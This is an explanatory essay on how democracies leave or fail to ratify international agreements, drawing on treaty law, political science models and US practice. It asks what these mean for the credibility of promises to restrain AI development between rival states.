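# How democracies leave international agreements, and why rivals doubt their promises of AI restraint

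## What it means for a democracy to leave or never join an agreement

Governments make agreements about trade, borders, pollution, weapons and much else, and no world authority enforces them. A government that no longer wants to keep an agreement can break it in secret while claiming to comply, which is a covert violation. It can also stop complying openly, most plainly by withdrawal, which means declaring that it is leaving an agreement it had joined. Lawyers also call this "denunciation" or "exit". A common claim is that democracies seldom cheat in secret but often leave openly, because an election has brought in a government that dislikes its predecessor's agreement. A related complaint is that democracies sign agreements but never complete the domestic approval that would make them binding.

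Withdrawal and covert violation harm a partner in different ways. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer pointed out that withdrawal is formal and public, whereas many breaches depend on concealment. The victim of a covert violation keeps limiting itself because it believes the other side is doing the same, and it may learn the truth only after the violator has gained an advantage. When a state withdraws, its partner usually knows when the obligation will end and can argue, prepare, and plan to drop its own limits. But the restraint still ends, and the partner does not get back whatever it gave up while the agreement lasted.

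An agreement on AI restraint might cap the computing power used to train a model, forbid training systems above some level of capability, or ban certain uses. A country that left an agreement with such a cap could resume development at once, perhaps with chips and staff already in place. A partner that had relied on the cap and held back its own development might not be able to catch up, even with a few months' notice.

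### The stages of an agreement, and where a democracy can drop out

Most of the general rules on joining and leaving treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It had 118 parties in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Its rules bind other states only to the extent that they have become customary law, which develops from the general practice of states.

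A government that walks out during negotiations breaks no promise, because it has not yet made one. If the talks succeed, the governments sign the agreement. A signature can bind a state by itself if the negotiators intend it to, but governments often sign major treaties subject to ratification, the later act by which a state formally tells the others that it consents to be bound. In many democracies a legislature must agree before the government can ratify, so a democracy can drop out after its own negotiators have accepted the text. The government may have changed its mind, or it may still want the deal but lack the votes, a situation the political scientist Robert Putnam called "involuntary defection".

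Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply with the treaty, and it lapses once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The George W. Bush administration did so with the treaty establishing the International Criminal Court, which the Clinton administration had signed, and commentators called this "unsigning".

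A treaty may not enter into force even after a state ratifies it. The text can set conditions for entry into force. If it sets none, every negotiating state must first consent, so a single legislature can hold up the whole agreement. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which needs ratification by particular states, was still not in force when Helfer discussed it in *Terminating Treaties* (2012).

Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and none may use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A new government is therefore bound by its predecessor's treaties. A parliament can put the country in breach by refusing the necessary money or legislation, even if ministers want to comply.

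Article 54 allows a party to leave either as the treaty provides or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. Some treaties allow withdrawal at any time, some only after an initial term of years or at fixed intervals, and some on a single occasion. Helfer found that the most common withdrawal clause requires advance notice, and that the great majority don't require a state to give reasons. The usual notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Most arms control treaties permit withdrawal only in particular circumstances, typically "extraordinary events" that endanger a country's supreme interests, but they let the departing state judge whether those circumstances exist. The state remains bound by its obligations until the notice period ends, and it stays answerable afterwards for violations it committed before its exit took effect.

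Under Article 56, the parties to a treaty with no exit clause are presumed to have no right to leave. A state can rebut this presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right, but it must still give at least twelve months' notice. The drafters could not agree on which kinds of treaty imply that right. Humphrey Waldock, who reported on the question to the United Nations' International Law Commission, proposed lists under which a state could leave an alliance or an ordinary trade treaty but not a treaty of peace or disarmament, which would continue indefinitely. His lists divided the Commission, and the final text left them out. Helfer recounts that scholars and governments have disagreed about the matter ever since. On Waldock's approach, a treaty limiting AI that had no exit clause would look much like a disarmament treaty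 and permit no exit, but a partner would be unwise to rely on that reading for its security.

A government may also argue that it can leave because circumstances have changed, but Article 62 makes this hard. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations that remain. A state also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. A government would struggle to meet this test by citing an election result, since everyone who signs a treaty with a democracy knows that elections are coming, and a new cabinet does not change the extent of the obligations. A leap in AI capability might be a stronger ground, although negotiators who write rules for a fast-moving technology can hardly claim that they did not foresee change.

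Finally, an agreement may expire. If it has a fixed term, a government hostile to it need only decline to extend it.

### Forms of defection

Political scientists often call any failure to cooperate "defection." Helfer objected that this lumps together acts with quite different legal and political consequences. The following table separates them.

| Form | What the government does | Position in law | What the partner learns |
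|---|---|---|---|
| Covert violation | Breaks the agreement while claiming to keep it | Breach | Nothing until it detects the cheating |
| Open non-compliance | Remains a party but publicly stops performing | Breach | The fact, often without warning |
| Lawful withdrawal | Declares its departure and follows the exit rules | No breach | The date, usually in advance |
| Withdrawal in breach of terms | Declares its departure but ignores the exit rules | The exit has no legal effect; ceasing to perform is a breach | The fact, with little or no warning |
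| Non-ratification | Signs but never consents to be bound | No breach if it respects Article 18 | Sometimes nothing definite for years |
| Abandonment of a political commitment | Drops an understanding that never bound it in law | No breach of treaty law | Whatever the government chooses to announce |

The United States withdrew lawfully from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. When it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, it abandoned what it had treated as a political commitment. The Vienna Convention's exit rules do not cover political commitments, because the convention applies only to written agreements between states that are "governed by international law". A president or prime minister can often make a political commitment without a vote in the legislature, and a successor can drop it as easily.

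Breach and lawful withdrawal also differ in the legal remedies they give the other party. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, roughly a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. Lawful withdrawal gives the remaining party no such right. It also cannot take the departing state before the treaty's tribunal for leaving, or impose the treaty's penalties. It could still retaliate in other ways, such as through trade sanctions, but Helfer doubted that states would do so often. The United States has long threatened by law to sanction countries that defy the international whaling commission, including countries that have left the whaling treaty, but the studies he consulted found that it had never imposed those sanctions.

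It is sometimes unclear whether a withdrawal is lawful. In March 2005 the United States announced that it was leaving a protocol that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about consular rights. The Court had heard three cases concerning foreigners on death row in American prisons. The protocol had no exit clause, and Helfer notes that the United States apparently meant to leave immediately, without the twelve months' notice that Article 56 requires. But it promised to comply with the judgments already given against it. By contrast, when North Korea tried to leave the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the committee that supervises the treaty concluded that no party could withdraw from it.

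When a democracy withdraws from a treaty, its obligations can end under international law but survive in domestic law, or the reverse. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) considers both kinds of case. A rival may therefore have to follow the democracy's courts as well as its foreign ministry.

### Exit as a designed feature and as a broken promise

Helfer's main argument in *Exiting Treaties* is that withdrawal is a normal part of how treaties work. Governments negotiate under uncertainty, and an exit clause protects them if the agreement turns out badly. More of them will therefore join, and they may accept deeper obligations than they would if they could never leave. A government that can no longer accept a treaty can also withdraw instead of habitually violating it. Threatening to leave can also start a renegotiation. The United States left the International Labour Organization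 and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed them to change, and later rejoined both.

The right to leave gives states insurance, but if leaving is too easy, they will do it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will put less effort into complying themselves. Governments may refuse to join if leaving is too hard, or may stay in and cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome. Helfer thought that negotiators had to make leaving neither too easy nor too hard, but he admitted that it was questionable whether they could strike that balance precisely.

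Other lawyers have been much more critical of exit. Wilfred Jenks, writing in 1969, called denunciation "a mask for anarchy" that weakens the structure of treaty obligations. The history of the League of Nations partly supports him. Germany, Italy and Japan all used their right to withdraw in the decade before the Second World War, and so escaped even the mild sanctions that the League had tried to impose. John Setear, in a study of the treaties protecting the ozone layer, argued that a bar on exit is presumably best because it commits the parties to cooperate indefinitely. Helfer replied that Setear had studied a treaty that every relevant state had already joined. A bar on exit may keep out states that have not yet joined. Jenks himself conceded that an exit clause can help a treaty win acceptance where conditions are likely to change.

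Helfer conjectured that a lawful withdrawal that is rare and well explained harms a state's reputation little more than declining to join would have, but that repeated withdrawals and refusals to ratify harm it about as much as a record of violations. His leading example was the United States, and he listed nine treaties that it had left or failed to ratify. He added that following the exit procedure does little to protect the reputation of a state that waits for its partners to perform, takes the benefit, and leaves before its own turn.

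Helfer's reassuring cases mostly differ from a limit on AI development. Members of a free-trade agreement can deny its benefits to a country that leaves, so few want to leave. Countries that share rules for air traffic control gain nothing by secretly breaking them, so a dissatisfied member does better to threaten publicly to leave. This is Helfer's explanation for why a government would announce its departure when it could cheat in secret. But under a limit on AI development, each side could gain by secretly exceeding it, and a country that left would keep whatever it had already gained from its partner's restraint. Helfer's explanation therefore doesn't apply to such an agreement. The claim about democracies suggests another possible explanation, that some governments may leave openly because they can't cheat in secret.

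Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty about every ten days. Many of these withdrawals were routine, with a government dropping a defunct treaty or replacing an old one with its successor. The count excludes threats to withdraw and bilateral treaties, the form that a Chinese-American agreement on AI might well take. It also does not show which countries leave most often. Helfer wrote that the evidence was equally consistent with a few countries leaving repeatedly and with withdrawals being spread evenly among countries.

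His individual examples do show that non-democracies also leave openly. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization after the Second World War. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, and Indonesia left the United Nations itself in 1965. All of them later returned and accepted the polite fiction that they had only paused their participation.

Those who leave are not necessarily the ones who would have complied had they stayed. Helfer cites a 1984 laboratory study by John Orbell and colleagues, who gave players in a cooperation game the option of leaving for a fixed payment. Cheats left more often than cooperators, although the experimenters had expected the opposite because cooperators were earning less. They attributed the result to an ethical or group-minded impulse that kept cooperators in the game. Individuals in a laboratory are a poor stand-in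 for governments, but the result is a reason not to assume that a country prone to leaving agreements openly will avoid cheating on them secretly, or the reverse.

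## Theory: why elections might strengthen or weaken a promise

People suspected popular governments of being fickle long before modern democracies existed. In 411 BC the Four Hundred overthrew the democracy in Athens and sent envoys to the Spartan king Agis to ask for peace. According to Thucydides, they told him that he should be readier to make terms with them than with the changeable people who had ruled before. But the Four Hundred themselves lost power within months. *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (Gaubatz 1996) opens with this passage, then disputes the view that democracies are too changeable to make reliable commitments.

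The best-known modern version of the complaint comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in *Democracy in America* (1835) that foreign policy calls for qualities that democracies mostly lack. He thought a democracy finds it hard to persevere with a fixed plan, keep its measures secret and wait patiently for results. Tocqueville was writing about statecraft in general, but his argument suggests that democracies are likely to leave treaties, because they struggle to persevere, and that they will usually leave openly instead of cheating, because they struggle to keep secrets.

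### Why a democratic promise might be reliable

Gaubatz argued that public opinion is steadier than critics suppose, that democracies replace their leaders under established rules, and that policies that need many people's agreement are hard to reverse. He also found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) replied in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that a long-lasting alliance does not necessarily have reliable members.

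Steady opinion may not be enough, however. If the electorate is almost evenly split and the two parties disagree about an agreement, a swing of a few percent can reverse the country's policy while nearly every voter's opinion stays the same.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, gave a different reason to believe democracies. He modelled an international crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers political damage at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. A leader who does not intend to fight therefore has a reason to back down early, so an adversary can treat a leader's refusal to do so as some evidence of willingness to fight. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back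 down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

His model is about threats in a crisis, but a treaty has to outlast the leader who signed it. A president who signs a limit on weapons and then abandons it breaks a personal promise, and opponents can say so. A successor who campaigned against the treaty made no such promise, and may even have promised to withdraw. Audience costs should therefore make a democratic promise more credible while the leader who made it holds office, but they may make it less credible after an election. They also do little to deter covert violations that voters are unlikely to discover.

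Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a country's commitments are more credible when its legislature is involved in making them, because the process brings out legislators' objections early and shows the other side how much support the deal has. An executive acting alone can make a deal quickly, but legislators can later obstruct it if it needs money or new laws. On this view, a partner should worry more about an agreement that the executive made by going around the legislature than about one that took years to approve. But a legislature that helped to make an agreement may be unable to keep the country in it if the executive can leave without its consent.

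Lipson (2003) combined several of these arguments in *Reliable Partners*. He argued that constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage", meaning they can settle conflicts with one another through durable agreements. His reasons included their constitutions, electorates, orderly succession of leaders and open politics. Because outsiders can watch a democracy argue about what it will do, it cannot easily bluff, deceive or launch a surprise attack. Lipson accepted that this openness weakens a democracy in bargaining, but he thought it also makes the democracy's promises more believable.

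Lipson was explaining agreements between two democracies, but in an agreement between the United States and China, only the United States would have open politics of this kind. American openness should still reassure China that the United States isn't secretly cheating. It would also let Chinese officials watch an American opposition party promise to leave the agreement, which might lower their confidence that it would last.

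### How domestic politics can undo a promise

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared a national leader to someone playing a game at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at one table, and legislators, party figures, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. A move that makes sense at one table may be disastrous at the other. Putnam therefore divided negotiation into two levels. At Level I the negotiators bargain with each other, and at Level II each side's constituents decide whether to ratify the result.

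Putnam used "ratify" broadly, to cover any domestic decision needed to approve a deal or carry it out. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund but trade unions withhold the cooperation it needs, ratification has failed in his sense. Autocracies can face the same difficulty. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty under the prevailing interpretation of the Meiji constitution.

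A country's win-set is the set of deals that would gain the necessary approval at home. An agreement has to fall within both countries' win-sets. Suppose two countries are negotiating a number between 0 and 100, and the first prefers low numbers while the second prefers high ones. The first country's legislature will accept anything up to 60, and the second's will accept anything from 40 up, so any deal between 40 and 60 can pass. If the second country requires a larger majority and its minimum rises to 55, only deals between 55 and 60 remain, all fairly good for that country. If its minimum rises to 65, no deal is possible.

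A small win-set is therefore a bargaining advantage, as long as it still overlaps with the other side's. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The warning was true, but it also helped the American bargaining position. A foreign government that hears such a warning has to judge how much it reflects a real constraint and how much it is a bargaining tactic.

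Small win-sets also increase the risk of involuntary defection. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress did not ratify the change. In 1985–87, German officials feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to cut the budget deficit even if it promised to, and this fear obstructed economic cooperation among Western countries. Putnam contrasted these cases with voluntary defection, in which a government reneges because it benefits from doing so. He admitted that outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, particularly since a negotiator can blame the legislature for a decision he wanted anyway. The distinction matters because penalties may deter a government that is tempted to renege but do little when a government lacks the votes to keep its promise.

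In Putnam's main example, democracies kept their promises, and he did not conclude that they are unreliable. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. The Germans and Japanese enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted, and nearly two years before his decision took full effect. Carter could have accepted their concessions and done nothing in return. Putnam thought he kept his promise because breaking it would have been very damaging politically and diplomatically. Powerful minorities inside all three governments had also wanted these policies for domestic reasons. But Ronald Reagan, who succeeded Carter before decontrol was due to finish, favoured it too, so the pledge was never tested by a successor who opposed it.

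### Agreements made with the next election in mind

In Putnam's scheme the constituents vote once, on a finished deal. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, considered what happens if an election follows and the winner can reopen the deal. In their model, a foreign government offers a domestic government a concession, such as a payment, to carry out a project. One domestic party is relatively friendly to the project and the other relatively hostile, but neither would carry it out without a concession. After the election, either government can propose a new concession. If the other refuses, the old one stands, and the domestic government decides whether to continue the project on those terms.

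A government hostile to an agreement can threaten more credibly to leave it, so it can often win more concessions from the foreign government. But it may also leave when most voters would prefer to stay. How voters weigh the two depends on the original terms. If the foreign government has already conceded a lot, there is little more to win, and voters lean towards the party friendly to the agreement, which will protect what they have. If the foreign government has conceded little, the hostile party is more attractive because it could win more.

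The effect of an approaching election depends on who is in office. A friendly incumbent and a foreign government both want the friendly party to win, and generous terms help it do so. Buisseret and Bernhardt show that the two may therefore sign a deal shortly before an election even if the project gives them no immediate joint gain. A hostile incumbent may refuse a deal near an election even if it would benefit both governments, because a good deal would make voters feel safe electing the friendly party to look after it. Syriza, a left-wing party, won power in Greece in January 2015 by opposing the terms of the country's bailout. It failed to obtain better terms but remained the largest party at the next election, and Buisseret and Bernhardt suggest that this effect on voters may help explain why.

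Elections can also reverse a standard result about win-sets. In Putnam's account, a friendly president gains leverage abroad when a hostile legislature becomes more hostile. But if the hostile side is a challenger in an election, becoming more extreme can reduce its chance of winning. The foreign government then has less need to protect the deal with generous terms, so it may offer the friendly president less.

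In the model, a foreign government can have reason to offer better terms even to a democracy that may soon leave the agreement, because those terms can make a hostile government less likely to win the election and any later government less likely to quit. If the deal doesn't affect the election, the two governments sign whenever the project yields an immediate joint gain, whatever they expect of the next government. The foreign government in the model pays only in periods when the project goes ahead, so it can stop paying when its partner stops performing. But a country that had held back its AI development for four years could not recover that time.

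*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) gives a less flattering account of why democratic governments sign treaties. It tries to explain why countries conclude so many environmental agreements with no effective enforcement. In its model, an incumbent negotiates a treaty that requires the country to cut pollution or suffer a sanction. Voters then choose between a green party and a brown party, which finds the cuts more burdensome. The winner decides whether to comply.

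In an invented example, complying costs the green party 2, the median voter 4 and the brown party 6. A government complies if the sanction is larger than its own cost of complying.

| Sanction | Green party | Brown party | What the median voter prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Complies | Complies | Compliance, which either party will deliver |
| 5 | Complies | Refuses | Compliance, so votes green |
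| 3 | Complies | Refuses | To take the sanction, so votes brown |

A sanction of 7 makes a strong treaty, which would survive any election, but it gives neither party an electoral advantage. A green incumbent does better with a sanction of 5 and a brown incumbent with a sanction of 3. Either of these makes a weak treaty, because compliance depends on who wins. Battaglini and Harstad show that when re-election matters enough to incumbents, both kinds choose a weak treaty, even though any treaty worth signing in their model should be strong. The treaties are also overambitious, because the incumbent knows that the country may not comply and tries to compensate by promising larger cuts than he would without an election.

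The argument holds only if voters care about the treaty, which is more plausible for climate policy than for many technical agreements. It also assumes that the foreign country will definitely impose the agreed sanction. Battaglini and Harstad remark that trade and arms control agreements usually have more specific enforcement than environmental ones, and they describe their statistical evidence as preliminary. Still, a rival could use the model to test a proposed agreement by asking whether its penalties would deter the political party that likes the agreement least, since that party may be the one that has to comply.

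### Punishing a leader instead of a country

If a democracy breaks or leaves an agreement, its former partner must decide how long to hold this against it. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, studied this question with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two countries each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A country receives T (temptation) if it defects while the other cooperates, R (reward) if both cooperate, P (punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it cooperates alone. Since T > R > P > S, each country does better by defecting whatever the other does. If they play only once, both defect, though both would be better off if both cooperated.

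Two countries that would each defect in a single prisoner's dilemma may cooperate if the game is repeated. Under a strategy called the grim trigger, each country cooperates until someone defects, after which both defect for ever. Cooperation can last if d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where d, the discount factor, is the weight a country gives to the next period relative to the present one. T is the payoff from defecting while the other country cooperates, R is the payoff when both cooperate, and P is the payoff when both defect. If these payoffs are 4, 3 and 2, d must be at least 1/2.

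McGillivray and Smith proposed punishing the leader who defected and resuming cooperation with the next one. Citizens could then end the punishment by replacing their leader, and they will do so if what they lose by removing a leader is no more than (R − P)d/(1 − d), the value of restoring cooperation. A leader who enjoys office therefore has another reason not to defect. If holding office is worth 10 per period on the same scale, cooperation needs a discount factor of only 1/11, so even very impatient leaders would keep their agreements.

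McGillivray and Smith's model also explains why voters would impose audience costs on a leader for breaking an agreement when the country, and therefore its voters, gain from the breach. The voters may be delighted that he broke it, but they remove him to get the other country's cooperation back.

The paper's best example of the fresh start comes from a monarchy. After the Gulf War, Gulf Arab states cut off aid to Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. They offered support again soon after he died in 1999, although they had little reason to expect his son to change Jordan's policies.

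Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to treaties between rivals. The additional discipline appears only if citizens can easily remove the leaders on both sides. If either leader is secure, cooperation requires the same conditions as under the ordinary grim trigger. This would presumably be true of an agreement between the United States and China, since Chinese voters cannot remove their leader at an election. McGillivray and Smith also assume that everyone within a country wants the same things from the game, so each new leader arrives ready to cooperate. A change of leader therefore repairs relations in their model, whereas in the cases that worry a democracy's partners, it ended the agreement, and voters may have chosen the new leader partly for that reason.

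Their idea could still help afterwards, because a rival that blamed only the government that left the agreement could make a new one with its successor. But the rival would have to accept that a later election might bring the agreement's opponents back.

### An illustration: how much risk of exit can cooperation survive?

This example adds electoral turnover to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of any real country's behaviour. Let T = 9, R = 3, P = 1, S = −9 and d = 0.9. The low value of S represents an agreement in which a side that restrains itself alone does very badly. One player is a democracy and the other is its rival. In each new period, there is a probability q that a new government in the democracy leaves the agreement for good. Otherwise, both sides follow the grim trigger.

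Suppose first that the democracy always gives notice, so that the rival can stop cooperating at the moment the exit takes effect. Let W be the value to the rival of continuing to cooperate, over and above what it would get if both sides defected for ever. This period it gains R − P, and with probability 1 − q the agreement survives into the next. So W = (R − P) + d(1 − q)W, which gives

W = (R − P)/[1 − d(1 − q)].

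If the rival cheats instead, it gains T − P = 8 once and nothing afterwards, so it keeps cooperating if W is at least 8. Rearranging gives d(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.75. This is the ordinary grim-trigger condition with d(1 − q) in place of d, so a risk of exit affects the rival exactly as impatience would. Cooperation survives at q = 0.10, where the left side is 0.81, but fails at q = 0.25, where it is 0.675.

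Now suppose that the democracy leaves without notice. The rival cooperates for one period too long and receives S instead of P. This possible loss lowers the value of cooperating to

W = [(R − P) − dq(P − S)]/[1 − d(1 − q)].

| Chance of exit per period (q) | W with notice | W without notice | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 8 |
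| 0.25 | 6.2 | −0.8 | 8 |

At q = 0.10, the rival cooperates if it will receive notice of an exit and cheats if it won't. It can tolerate an exit probability of up to about 0.167 per period with notice, but only about 0.074 without it. If each period is a year, these limits correspond to roughly a 52% and a 26% chance of exit over a four-year presidential term.

In this example, the rival cheats. The democracy never violates the agreement in secret, but the chance that it will openly leave makes the agreement less valuable to the rival, which may then decide to violate it covertly and take the one-time gain while it can.

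In the model, notice protects a rival completely, but in practice it may not. The notice periods in draft AI treaties would help a rival only to the extent that it could rebuild what it had given up before the period ended. If it could rebuild only part, the value of cooperating would lie between the values in the two middle columns.

The game also leaves out re-entry. Suppose that after an exit the democracy has a 25% chance of rejoining in each period, while a rival that cheats still loses cooperation permanently. At q = 0.25 with notice, W then rises from 6.2 to about 11.8, and cooperation survives. A democracy that leaves often but also returns often may therefore be a tolerable partner if its absences do no lasting damage. They might do lasting damage in a race to develop a decisive technology, but the game's fixed payoffs cannot represent a lead that grows over time.

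The model also assumes that verification is good enough for the democracy to discover cheating after one period. If the rival could cheat for two periods before discovery, its expected gain from cheating at q = 0.10 would rise from 8 to about 14.5. That is more than the 10.5 it gets from cooperating with notice, so the agreement would fail at a risk of exit where it could otherwise hold.

Finally, q is fixed here, but Buisseret and Bernhardt's work suggests that it should depend on the terms of the agreement, which affect who wins the next election and whether the winner wants to leave. A rival that offered better terms would receive less from each period of cooperation, but might get more periods.

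## United States law and practice on joining and leaving agreements

How likely the United States is to leave an agreement after an election depends partly on who has the legal power to withdraw. Article II of the Constitution allows the president to make treaties if two thirds of the senators present agree, but it has no rule on leaving them. Presidents have come to leave treaties on their own authority. They have also joined agreements without the two-thirds vote, and the next president can easily leave an agreement that a predecessor joined alone.

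### Four routes into an agreement

An Article II treaty goes to the Senate after the government has signed it. The Senate gives or refuses consent, sometimes with conditions. If it consents, the president then decides whether to ratify the treaty, although people often say that the Senate ratifies treaties.

For a congressional-executive agreement, both houses of Congress authorise the president by ordinary majorities, before or after the negotiations. The United States joins most of its large trade agreements this way. In 2010 Congress authorised membership of the International Renewable Energy Agency in one paragraph, now in the U.S. Code as *Acceptance of statute and membership*. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers, and Congress does not vote on it. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) puts the Paris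 climate agreement in this category. A president can make a political commitment, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, without formal approval.

| Route | Who must approve | Example | Who can end it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | United Nations climate convention | The president, though some lawyers dispute the power |
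| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in each house | World Health Organization | The president, though only Congress can repeal the laws that carry it out |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Paris Agreement | The president |
| Political commitment | The president | 2015 Iran deal | The president, without any legal notice |

Executive agreements have made up more than 90% of American international agreements since the Second World War. Most are routine, but the proportion shows how seldom presidents now use the treaty procedure in Article II.

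Congress can also override an agreement without leaving it, because when a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts apply the later one. In an early example from 1888, Congress barred Chinese labourers who had left the United States from returning, contrary to treaties of 1868 and 1880. A year later the Supreme Court acknowledged the conflict but upheld the statute. China still had a good complaint under international law, but no American court would act on it.

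A president who wanted to agree to AI restraint might need Congress to act whichever route he chose. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 forbids the government to accept an obligation that limits American armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through an Article II treaty or further legislation. A binding limit on military AI would probably count. A limit on civilian models might not, but the president would need legal power over the companies that train them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president cannot by himself turn a treaty obligation into domestic law if the treaty lacks that effect. Unless an existing statute gave him enough power, he would have to ask Congress for a new one. If Congress refused, the United States would defect involuntarily, even though the agreement had never needed a vote.

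### How the two-thirds rule defeats agreements

In June 1919 President Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles, which made peace with Germany and created the League of Nations. Republicans held a narrow majority in the Senate. Their leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, offered to approve the treaty with a list of reservations, the most important of which was that the United States would have no duty to defend other League members unless Congress agreed. Wilson thought the reservations would ruin the League and told Democrats to vote against Lodge's version. On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with reservations by 55 votes to 39, and without them by 53 to 38.

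The Senate voted again on the treaty, this time with reservations attached, on 19 March 1920. The vote was 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of the required two thirds. Twenty-three of the opponents were Democrats, most of them following Wilson's instructions. If seven of those Democrats had switched sides, the Senate would have approved the treaty.

In Putnam's terms, Wilson had brought home a deal outside the Senate's win-set. But he could probably have taken the United States into the League on Lodge's terms, so the defection was only partly involuntary. France suffered either way. At the peace conference, it had dropped its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany in return for American and British promises to defend France, before it knew whether the United States could keep its promise. The Senate never voted on the American promise, and the British one lapsed because it depended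 on the American one.

The closest modern parallel is the Senate's vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. President Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate in 1997. Republicans left it in committee for two years, then agreed to a vote at short notice. Clinton realised he would lose, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay. But the Senate had set its timetable by unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused to change it. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators, including only four Republicans, voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it, and one voted "present".

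Most senators in March 1920 wanted to join the League in some form, but the two-thirds rule stopped them. The test-ban treaty would have failed even under simple majority rule. Its defeat also harmed other countries less than the defeat of Versailles had harmed France, because the United States had stopped explosive tests in 1992 and did not resume them after the vote. China, which had signed on the same day as the United States, had not ratified either. The other countries lost a treaty in force, with a legal ban and a right to on-site inspections.

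### How presidents came to leave alone

In 1798 Congress passed a law declaring that the United States was no longer bound by its treaties with France. According to the law professor Curtis Bradley, American officials assumed for the next century that a president needed authorisation from Congress to end a treaty. In the twentieth century presidents increasingly ended treaties on their own, and the issue reached the Supreme Court in 1979.

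President Carter gave notice that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. The People's Republic of China had made this a condition of full diplomatic relations. Senator Barry Goldwater sued, arguing that Carter needed the approval of the Senate or Congress. In *Goldwater v. Carter*, the leading American case on leaving treaties, the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not decide. Lewis Powell thought it was premature, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. Only William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the merits, and he relied on the president's power to recognise foreign governments, which would not cover most treaties.

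The decision therefore did not settle the constitutional question, but Carter's withdrawal stood, and later presidents followed his example. When George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, Representative Dennis Kucinich sued, and in 2002 a district court dismissed that case as a political question too. Nevitt and Patel conclude that historical practice, a passive Congress and reluctant courts have given presidents control over treaty exits.

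Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, rejects this account of the law. He argues that the president has no general power to withdraw from agreements on his own and that *Goldwater* did not give him one. Under Koh's "mirror image" rule, leaving would require the same kind of approval as joining, so a president would need Congress or two thirds of the Senate to leave an Article II treaty. No court has adopted the rule. Anyone suing to stop a withdrawal would also have to show standing, meaning a legal injury that entitles them to sue. E&E News reported in *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty* that legal scholars expect this to be difficult.

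The rule would make Article II treaties much harder to leave, but it would have little effect on agreements that a president had joined alone. It might also make the Senate warier of approving a treaty, since leaving it later could require a large majority.

### Attempts by Congress to restrict exit

Congress can attach conditions to exit when it first approves an agreement. In 1948 it accepted the World Health Organization's constitution, which has no exit clause, while reserving the right to leave on one year's notice. Donald Trump gave notice in July 2020, but Joe Biden won the election that November and cancelled the withdrawal before the notice period ended. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United Nations' *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (2025) listed 22 January 2026 as the date of departure under Congress's resolution. The notice period gave voters time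 to reverse the exit in 2020, but a year is too short for that when a president gives notice at the start of his term.

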